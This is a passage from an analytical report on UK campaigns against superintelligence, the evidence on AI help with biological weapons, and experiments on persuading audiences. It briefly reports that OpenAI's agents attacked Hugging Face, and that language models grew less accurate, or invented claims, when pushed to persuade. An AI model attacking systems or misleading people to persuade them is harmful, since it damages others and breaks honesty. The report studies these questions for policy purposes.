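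The assessment is less independent than it looks. Its writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied data and commented on a draft. The writers disclose this, and they concede that they do not know how many parliamentarians would have reached similar views anyway and that signatures are not policy. Their conclusion that ControlAI is among the best ways to spend money on preventing extinction also requires an estimate of how much each signature reduces the risk, which counting signatures cannot provide.

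They also looked at who was lobbying the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the AI industry had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, as lgonza says, and ControlAI's campaign was aimed mainly at backbenchers, whom this count leaves out. Even so, ministers had plenty of opportunity to hear the industry's side.

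### From signatures to a bill

The campaign reached the floor of the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, when Lord Fairfax opened a debate by asking the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban. He also recommended *Ex Machina*, a film in which an AI will not let anyone unplug it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath secured a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

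Ministers were noncommittal. Baroness Lloyd told Lord Hunt on 26 January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had written in an answer that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

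In an exchange on 3 February, one speaker overstated what another had just said about superintelligence. Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive, and Lord Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. In Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*, the next speaker thanks him for indicating that it "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years". This version presented the opinion of some experts as a general expectation and shortened the timeline from four years to two.

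On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that ControlAI had helped to draft. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises, but could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs from several parties backed the amendment. A parliamentarian who doubted that superintelligence was near could still support these powers, because they also covered cyberattacks by people using ordinary AI.

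Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would make developing or operating superintelligence a crime, restrict "precursors" that could contribute to it, and require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel said in his speech that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also said "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU, so the argument was now framed around national sovereignty rather than extinction.

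The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This makes superintelligence a threat by definition, leaving only the question of whether a particular system qualifies. That is very hard to judge before the system exists, which is presumably why the bill also restricts precursors. But Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes precursors as any resources or inputs that could be used in development, and many of those, such as powerful chips, are also used to build the specialised AI that ControlAI praises in its statement.

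*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. More than 70 MPs and peers then went well beyond the original statement by asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November 2026. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called this one unlikely to pass.

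The proposed shutdown powers have also made little progress. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who also supports the campaign, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq reports that the government has rejected the idea.

### What select committees do differently

A select committee is a small cross-party group of MPs, peers or both. It announces the questions it wants to answer, invites anyone to send written evidence, and interviews witnesses in public. It publishes the transcripts, so readers can check its conclusions against what the witnesses said. The government is expected to reply to those conclusions in writing.

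The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used this procedure in its February 2024 report on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The report came out months before ControlAI's campaign began. The committee thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It called fears of extinction exaggerated and worried that they were distracting the government from more immediate problems. But it wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it did not trust voluntary promises from a few companies.

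The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into what regulation might be needed to protect human rights from AI. It took written evidence until 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Witnesses disagreed, and Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reports that some experts told the committee the government's "deregulatory" approach would not protect people's rights. The committee also questioned the equality, data protection and communications regulators, followed by Google, Microsoft and Meta. It questioned Narayan after the companies, so he had to defend the government's policy to members who had already heard it criticised.

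Committees respond to authority too. Before questioning Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrollable AI, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights read out Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would supersede humans. Hawking was a physicist, and citing him lent the warning authority much as citing Bill Gates did in ControlAI's briefings. Unlike with the briefings, a company or a minister could answer Yampolskiy on the record.

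In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing the scale and seriousness of the threats to human rights. Sobel has served on the committee during this Parliament, so its report is not wholly independent of the campaign, though members of other parties also had to agree to it.

A third committee, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, reported in the autumn. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met that threshold. The committee asked for a regulator with the power to pause risky training and delay or prohibit a model's release.

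### Why the verdicts differed

The campaign and the committees were partly addressing different questions. The Lords committee considered language models and their likely effects over the next few years, while ControlAI asked about systems that did not exist yet and gave no date for their arrival. A parliamentarian could agree with both, since a danger that is remote in 2024 can still justify passing a law before it arrives.

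Parliamentarians who are unconvinced by ControlAI don't sign, so the list of supporters doesn't show their doubt. An unconvinced committee member can object to a paragraph and have it weakened, so a committee's conclusions tend to include qualifications. Committees are therefore better at describing disagreement, but they can also be slow to accept an alarming claim that is true.

The evidence had also changed by 2026. The two later committees reported after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the chair of the science committee asked Narayan about those agents on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). All three committees wanted legal duties for developers, which the campaign's original statement had also called for. The remaining dispute was whether Parliament should ban superintelligence outright or let a regulator stop dangerous projects case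 by case.

The attack supports the campaign's claim that developers cannot reliably contain their systems. But a regulator with powers over training and testing would also try to prevent this kind of failure, so the attack is weak evidence that only a ban would be enough. The Lords committee's forecast for its first three years runs until February 2027, and nothing has contradicted it so far. The committee also hoped that concern about existential risk would fade as people understood the technology better, but that has not happened so far.

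## Claims that AI helps make biological weapons, and the trials that tested them

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. ControlAI gave British parliamentarians no such timeframe for the danger it described. At the time of Amodei's testimony, hardly any public research had compared people using AI with people using only a search engine. Researchers have since run several such comparisons, including a randomised trial in a working laboratory.

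### What Amodei told the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) separated what his company had observed from what it expected. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply specialised knowledge that an attacker would not find in textbooks or through Google. The models of 2023 could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, unless developers and governments put appropriate safeguards in place.

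Amodei extrapolated from growth in the resources that go into AI. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these figures imply that effective computing power grows roughly six- to twentyfold each year. But they don't measure how much better a model becomes at a particular task, or how often an amateur using it would succeed in a laboratory. Amodei had watched models improve steadily with computing power since 2018, which gave him some grounds for confidence. However, he gave the senators no measurements for biology, only an outline and the offer of a private briefing.

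Amodei had a good reason to withhold the details, since a precise account of where AI helps an attacker would be useful to one. Without those details, the senators had to rely on cues, such as his statements that his collaborators were "world-class" and that the officials he had briefed had all found the results disquieting.

His spoken warning was also starker. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left out the condition about safeguards in his opening remarks. At the end he urged the senators to prepare for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

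### How the senators used the warning

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, had read the testimony in advance. He said in his opening statement that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that the time "may be shorter". His summary omitted Amodei's upper figure of three years and the word "risk". Blumenthal used this urgency to argue for a new agency, licences for high-risk AI development and independent audits.

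Later he said all the witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years off, and he linked it to engineered viruses. Amodei answered that he expected the biological risk in two to three years and truly autonomous AI somewhat later. Yoshua Bengio, another witness, said the timing was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades. These corrections were useful but concerned superhuman AI. Nobody at the hearing was likely to challenge the biological forecast, because all three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

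Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) made biology the main story, but the senators' questions ranged more widely. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked mostly about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and low-paid workers in Kenya, while Amy Klobuchar asked about election deepfakes and telephone scams. Amodei raised his forecast during the exchange about chips, saying that new American factories would take five to seven years to build and the dangerous applications might take only two or three.

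### Citations without a comparison group

That autumn, in *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) checked the citations about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn proposed two tests for the evidence. A model adds to the danger only if it provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and only if lacking that information is what stops them. An encyclopedia explains gunpowder, so preventing a chatbot from explaining it achieves nothing. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

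The cited research was weak by these tests. In the experiment that policy papers cited most often, students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots and received alarming answers. No comparison group tried to find the same things with a search engine, so the experiment would have looked alarming even if chatbots added nothing. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers had the same flaw. One of its co-authors later agreed that a search-only group would have made the work more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it.

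The policy paper also cited a newspaper report of Amodei's testimony. Research that looked separate from the company therefore cited the company's own judgement, which was based on data that outsiders could not see.

1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's statements were some evidence, but thought they were far too little to justify a law. 1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported many of the researchers, and suggested it might have been paying for conclusions it already wanted. Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited for the other side. The funding justified checking the experiments, but they lacked a comparison group, which was a much better reason to doubt them.

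Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper explicitly did not claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but noted that the paper's recommendations applied soon or immediately. An employee of SecureBio, the group behind the experiments, said that biosecurity researchers often have evidence that is too dangerous to publish, but admitted that someone who misreads secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence should invite trusted opponents to examine their reasoning and pay them for their time, a step that none of the senators had asked for in July.

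### The first comparisons with internet search

In January 2024, OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published a study with the missing comparison between people with and without a chatbot. RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and some with the internet alone. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither gain was statistically significant.

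The biosecurity researcher Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating either study as conclusive. Both were small and tested only whether people could plan or find information. RAND nevertheless announced that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, a claim that went well beyond what its experiment tested. OpenAI had applied a statistical correction, and critics objected that the gains would have counted as significant without it. Such corrections reduce the number of chance results that appear significant when researchers make many comparisons, but they also make a real effect easier to miss.

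Both sides could soon cite RAND. In 2025 it published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title seems to contradict the 2024 announcement. The models had improved in between and the two papers used different methods, so a politician who says only that "RAND found" something about AI and biological weapons tells listeners very little.

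### A trial with 153 novices

None of these studies showed whether AI helps people do the practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were turned off.

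Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on stages of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome in advance.

Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

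| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical single task, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

A ratio above 1 means that AI helped. The interval in the first row ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it, because nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

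Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

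Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They decided to do this after seeing how few people had finished, so the result deserves less trust than a planned one. The model's best estimate is that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If a novice had a 20% chance of succeeding at a task without AI, the chance with AI would be about 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

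A campaigner could therefore say truthfully that novices with AI did slightly worse, or that AI makes success 42% more likely, but both statements leave out the interval. The trial's results make a tenfold effect very unlikely for these novices and these models, while a doubling remains possible. How much a doubling would matter depends on two things the trial did not measure: how many people would attempt an attack and how close they would otherwise come to succeeding.

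There were other signs that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. On one core task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a gap only slightly too small to be statistically significant. But participants who used the models more did no better on that task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

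Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful than they had at first, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had overestimated how many participants would succeed, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. People who have not watched novices use these models may easily overestimate how much the models help.

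### Why the trial leaves 2026 open

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might use the models better, or connect them to specialised tools. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. It also did not measure how much AI helps people who already have training. In OpenAI's study, the experts gained more from AI than the students did, though only the experts had a version that would not refuse dangerous questions.

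The trial's largest limitation is the age of the models it tested. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Stronger models have come out since then. The small average effect in mid-2025 is some reason to expect a gradual rise rather than a sudden one, but nobody can infer the effect of a 2026 model from it. A careful trial takes longer than the industry takes to replace the models being tested, which is a practical example of the evidence dilemma.

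### What the developers' classifications add

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on precautions before the trial was over. Anthropic put its stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as the California working group noted. In July, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies kept similar precautions into 2026 for the stronger models that followed.

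Hong's trial, which included Claude Opus 4, did not prove Anthropic too cautious. Anthropic had said only that it could not exclude a serious danger, and neither could Hong and colleagues. Because Anthropic claimed no more than that, the classification does not confirm Amodei's forecast either. "We cannot rule it out" describes the limits of a company's tests. It is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but a legislator who quotes it as a finding of danger has misread it.

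Outsiders can see how a company classifies a model, read its summary of the tests and try the public version, but they usually cannot see the test questions and answers or use the model without its safeguards. OpenAI published its scores and methods in 2024 but withheld the tasks and the marking scheme, so outsiders could not check whether a high score meant that a plan was dangerous. Walsh notes that companies have a conflict of interest when they study their own products, while independent researchers often lack access to the versions they need to test.

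Hong's trial partly got around this problem. The researchers had access to models with the classifiers turned off, and specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on what was safe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was one of the funders, had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it about the design. But it had no authority over the trial, and the registered plan and blind judging would have made it hard for anyone to bias the result.

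### Judging the 2023 warning

Amodei's defenders can point out that he told the senators existing models were unreliable, and that most of what he asked for was testing and research into better tests. Those would have been worth having even if he was wrong about biology. Waiting would have been risky, because safeguards take time to develop and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. A legislature that insisted on a laboratory trial first would have waited until February 2026 for an uncertain answer about old models. Part of his forecast also came true, as Hong and colleagues note that by 2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge.

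The case that Amodei overstated the danger begins with his phrase "all the missing pieces", which suggests that attackers mainly lack knowledge a model can supply. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that much of the relevant information was already online, and that people have rarely turned theory into a working biological weapon. Two years after the testimony, at the early end of his forecast range, about 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core tasks in a well-stocked laboratory. The models' filters were off, so they cannot explain the failures, and the models often gave wrong technical answers. Amodei also gave no probability for his "substantial risk", so no later result could clearly show that he was wrong.

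Each side is right about part of the testimony. Anthropic's observations and the size of the possible harm justified the tests that Amodei wanted, but not the dates he predicted. He presented the dates as a simple extrapolation, although he was guessing how computing power would translate into a novice's success in the laboratory, and he repeated them without the condition that made them more defensible. Blumenthal's version, which put the dangers two years away or less, had even weaker support. It could strengthen the case for starting tests quickly, but a ban on releasing open models would have needed evidence that nobody had shown the senators. Amodei himself told them that the open models released by then carried relatively limited risks.

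## Public debates and talks on extinction risk: what moves an audience

In June 2023, a month before Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons, an audience in Toronto watched leading AI researchers debate whether AI threatened human existence. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard an advocate argue one side of that debate and respond to a moderator's objections. The organisers of both events polled people before and after, so we can see how much opinion shifted in each audience.

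### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Toronto series in which invited speakers argue over a motion. On 22 June 2023 the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter that spring calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

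In a Munk Debate, the side that gains votes during the evening wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. At the start of the debate on AI, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. When the voting system failed at the end, the moderator asked for a show of hands, an unexplained result of 61% to 39% appeared on the screen, and the organisers then collected votes by email. In the final tally the sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, had gained three or four points and so won, although almost two-thirds of voters still supported the motion. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a post on a technology blog, gives the gain as 4%.

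The number of people who voted by email is unknown. If 1,000 people voted each time, and the two groups were independent random samples, the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such polls varies by chance, would be √(0.67 × 0.33/1,000 + 0.63 × 0.37/1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. If nobody's opinion had changed, the gap between the polls would be 4.2 points (1.96 standard errors) or less 19 times out of 20. A three-point shift is therefore well within the range expected from chance, and a four-point shift is just inside it.

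The real samples were not independent, since many people presumably voted both times. If the organisers had matched each person's two votes, they could have detected a smaller change. But voting by email can distort the result, because supporters and opponents may reply at different rates. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 60% of its opponents replied, the opponents' share would rise from 33% to 37% without anyone changing their mind.

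The scoring rule also favoured the sceptics, because they started with fewer votes and so had more people to win over. If each side had converted a tenth of the other's supporters, the sceptics would have gained 6.7 points and lost 3.3. They would have won by 3.4 points, about the margin in the final tally, even if their arguments had been no more persuasive than their opponents'.

### What the speakers disagreed about

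Bengio argued that language models had improved faster than most researchers expected, which left less time to adapt, and that society could not prepare for a danger it refused to acknowledge. He supported regulation by citing oil companies that had known about global warming. Tegmark put the burden of proof on those who considered the technology safe.

LeCun replied that people would not be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control, and that engineers would make advanced systems safe by improving them step by step. He saw no link between intelligence and a desire for power. He also predicted that large language models would soon be obsolete, which has not happened so far. Mitchell called the fears ungrounded speculation and said people had always been afraid of new technology. She worried that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing.

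Mitchell also suggested that a very intelligent machine would know what people wanted. The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, though nobody on stage used the term. According to this thesis, a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a machine could understand human wishes perfectly and still pursue something else. This implies that a capable system with a dangerous goal is possible, but people sometimes wrongly take it to show that engineers are likely to build one.

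The two sides' claims were often compatible. Bengio and Tegmark described what advanced AI could do if nobody prevented it, while LeCun predicted that people would prevent it. They disagreed about whether developers would notice the danger in time and be able and willing to act, which depends on companies and governments as much as on the technology. Mitchell's point about present harms did not bear on the motion, because AI could be causing harm now and still threaten human existence later.

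The motion was also vague, with no probability or date, so a listener who put the risk of extinction at 2% could have voted either way. The speakers did not explain what an existential risk was until partway through, so some people may have cast their first vote on whether AI worried them in general. Nobody in the concert hall had time to check a claim that evening, whereas a group of forecasters had spent months of 2022 debating much the same question.

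### A talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 11 March 2026 he spoke about the book at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and another 13 answering questions from the audience. Kestin asked, among other things, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

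About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed an anonymous survey both before and after. The main question, about extinction or disempowerment, came from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with the added assumption that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move a whole range at a time. It rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and more than half of the respondents did not change their answer.

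| Prior familiarity with the arguments | Respondents | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All 89, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

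Unlike the shift in Toronto, this one is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 8,500 times.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with LeCun or Mitchell, or after an hour thinking about the question alone. Some may have raised their estimate because the speaker plainly hoped they would, though anonymity should have reduced that pressure. The people who came to hear about a book with that title were also unusual. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023, although the researchers' question did not include the added assumption. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed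 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a less interested audience would respond.

Soares was also assessing his own talk, and his co-author was the moderator. That doesn't alter the counts, and the two men reported the experts' answers and listed most of these weaknesses themselves. Their stake in the talk matters more for how they interpret the results. Confidence rose along with the estimates, most of all among newcomers, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. But listeners misled by a fluent speaker would also become more confident.

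The evidence that the people who knew most saw through the talk is slight. There were only ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard "a great deal", there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The experts had also probably heard the arguments before, and people who learn nothing new have no reason to change their minds. Newcomers should change their estimates when they hear a good argument for the first time. The pattern in the table therefore fits an audience that weighed the arguments sensibly, but it also fits one in which the least informed people were the easiest to sway.

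### Giving experts something to read

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, all with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. Three were an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people intend, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

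Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though it didn't clearly move them more than the other texts did. One expert objected that one of the readings extrapolated naively from a set of data points, an objection that could also apply to Amodei's forecast to the Senate.

Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that may escape control. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly split, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field also attended.

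The survey also found that experts who knew more about AI safety research were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research, but it could also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. If ignorance were the main cause, a good summary by Russell should have helped, and Field couldn't show that it did.

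### Extinction or concrete harms

People who change their estimate of a risk will not necessarily act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want the public to act should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, extinction had the least potential to mobilise people.

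The researchers' three explanations are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't show which is responsible. The researchers also point out that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

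A larger British trial got a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the preregistered trial, in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores appear to be relative to the most effective theme, not percentages of readers who were ready to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

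The post finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. About 300 people joined the largest protest held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to London to march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The evidence on public concern is also less consistent than campaigners suggest. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach, who works for the foundation, and his colleagues say it has held steady at around 60%. The surveys may have asked different questions.

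*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a similar lesson about style from an experiment with short stories. Vivid accounts may raise concern, especially if they show how the danger affects individual people. The post warns that they can also raise too much concern, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done about nuclear power.

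None of these results bears on whether extinction is likely, because people's willingness to act can be out of proportion to the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, are advising campaigners. They accept that the existential risk is real and want support for "policy demand", a phrase that the Centre's *From catastrophic to concrete* also uses in its summary of the paper.

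Part of that advice relies on the availability heuristic, a known error in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the story of a teenager's suicide leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and recommend stories of this kind "regardless of how common they may be". A true story about a child is evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a death, but using it because the audience will overestimate how often this happens puts persuasion ahead of evidence, even if the cause is good.

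A more honest version of the strategy is to campaign for rules that could reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harms, such as mandatory testing and incident reports. A campaigner can truthfully recommend these rules to parents for their children's sake. But people who join a campaign to protect children have not endorsed its views on extinction, and politicians should not count them as supporters of those views. The advice also applies more to mass campaigns than to private meetings. ControlAI won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for a statement that put extinction in its first sentence.

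### What skill can do without better evidence

The better speaker can win a debate with the weaker case. Two large experiments on persuasion by AI help to separate the effect of the speaker's skill from the effect of the evidence, although neither was designed to study beliefs about extinction.

The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The issues were politically balanced, so the models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions. The researchers told the models to use one of eight approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be persuasive. Tailoring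 the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model trying to produce many facts runs out of good ones. People responded to the amount of apparent evidence and could not tell how much of it was sound.

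The second experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Members of the public talked by text with a persuader without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

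| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

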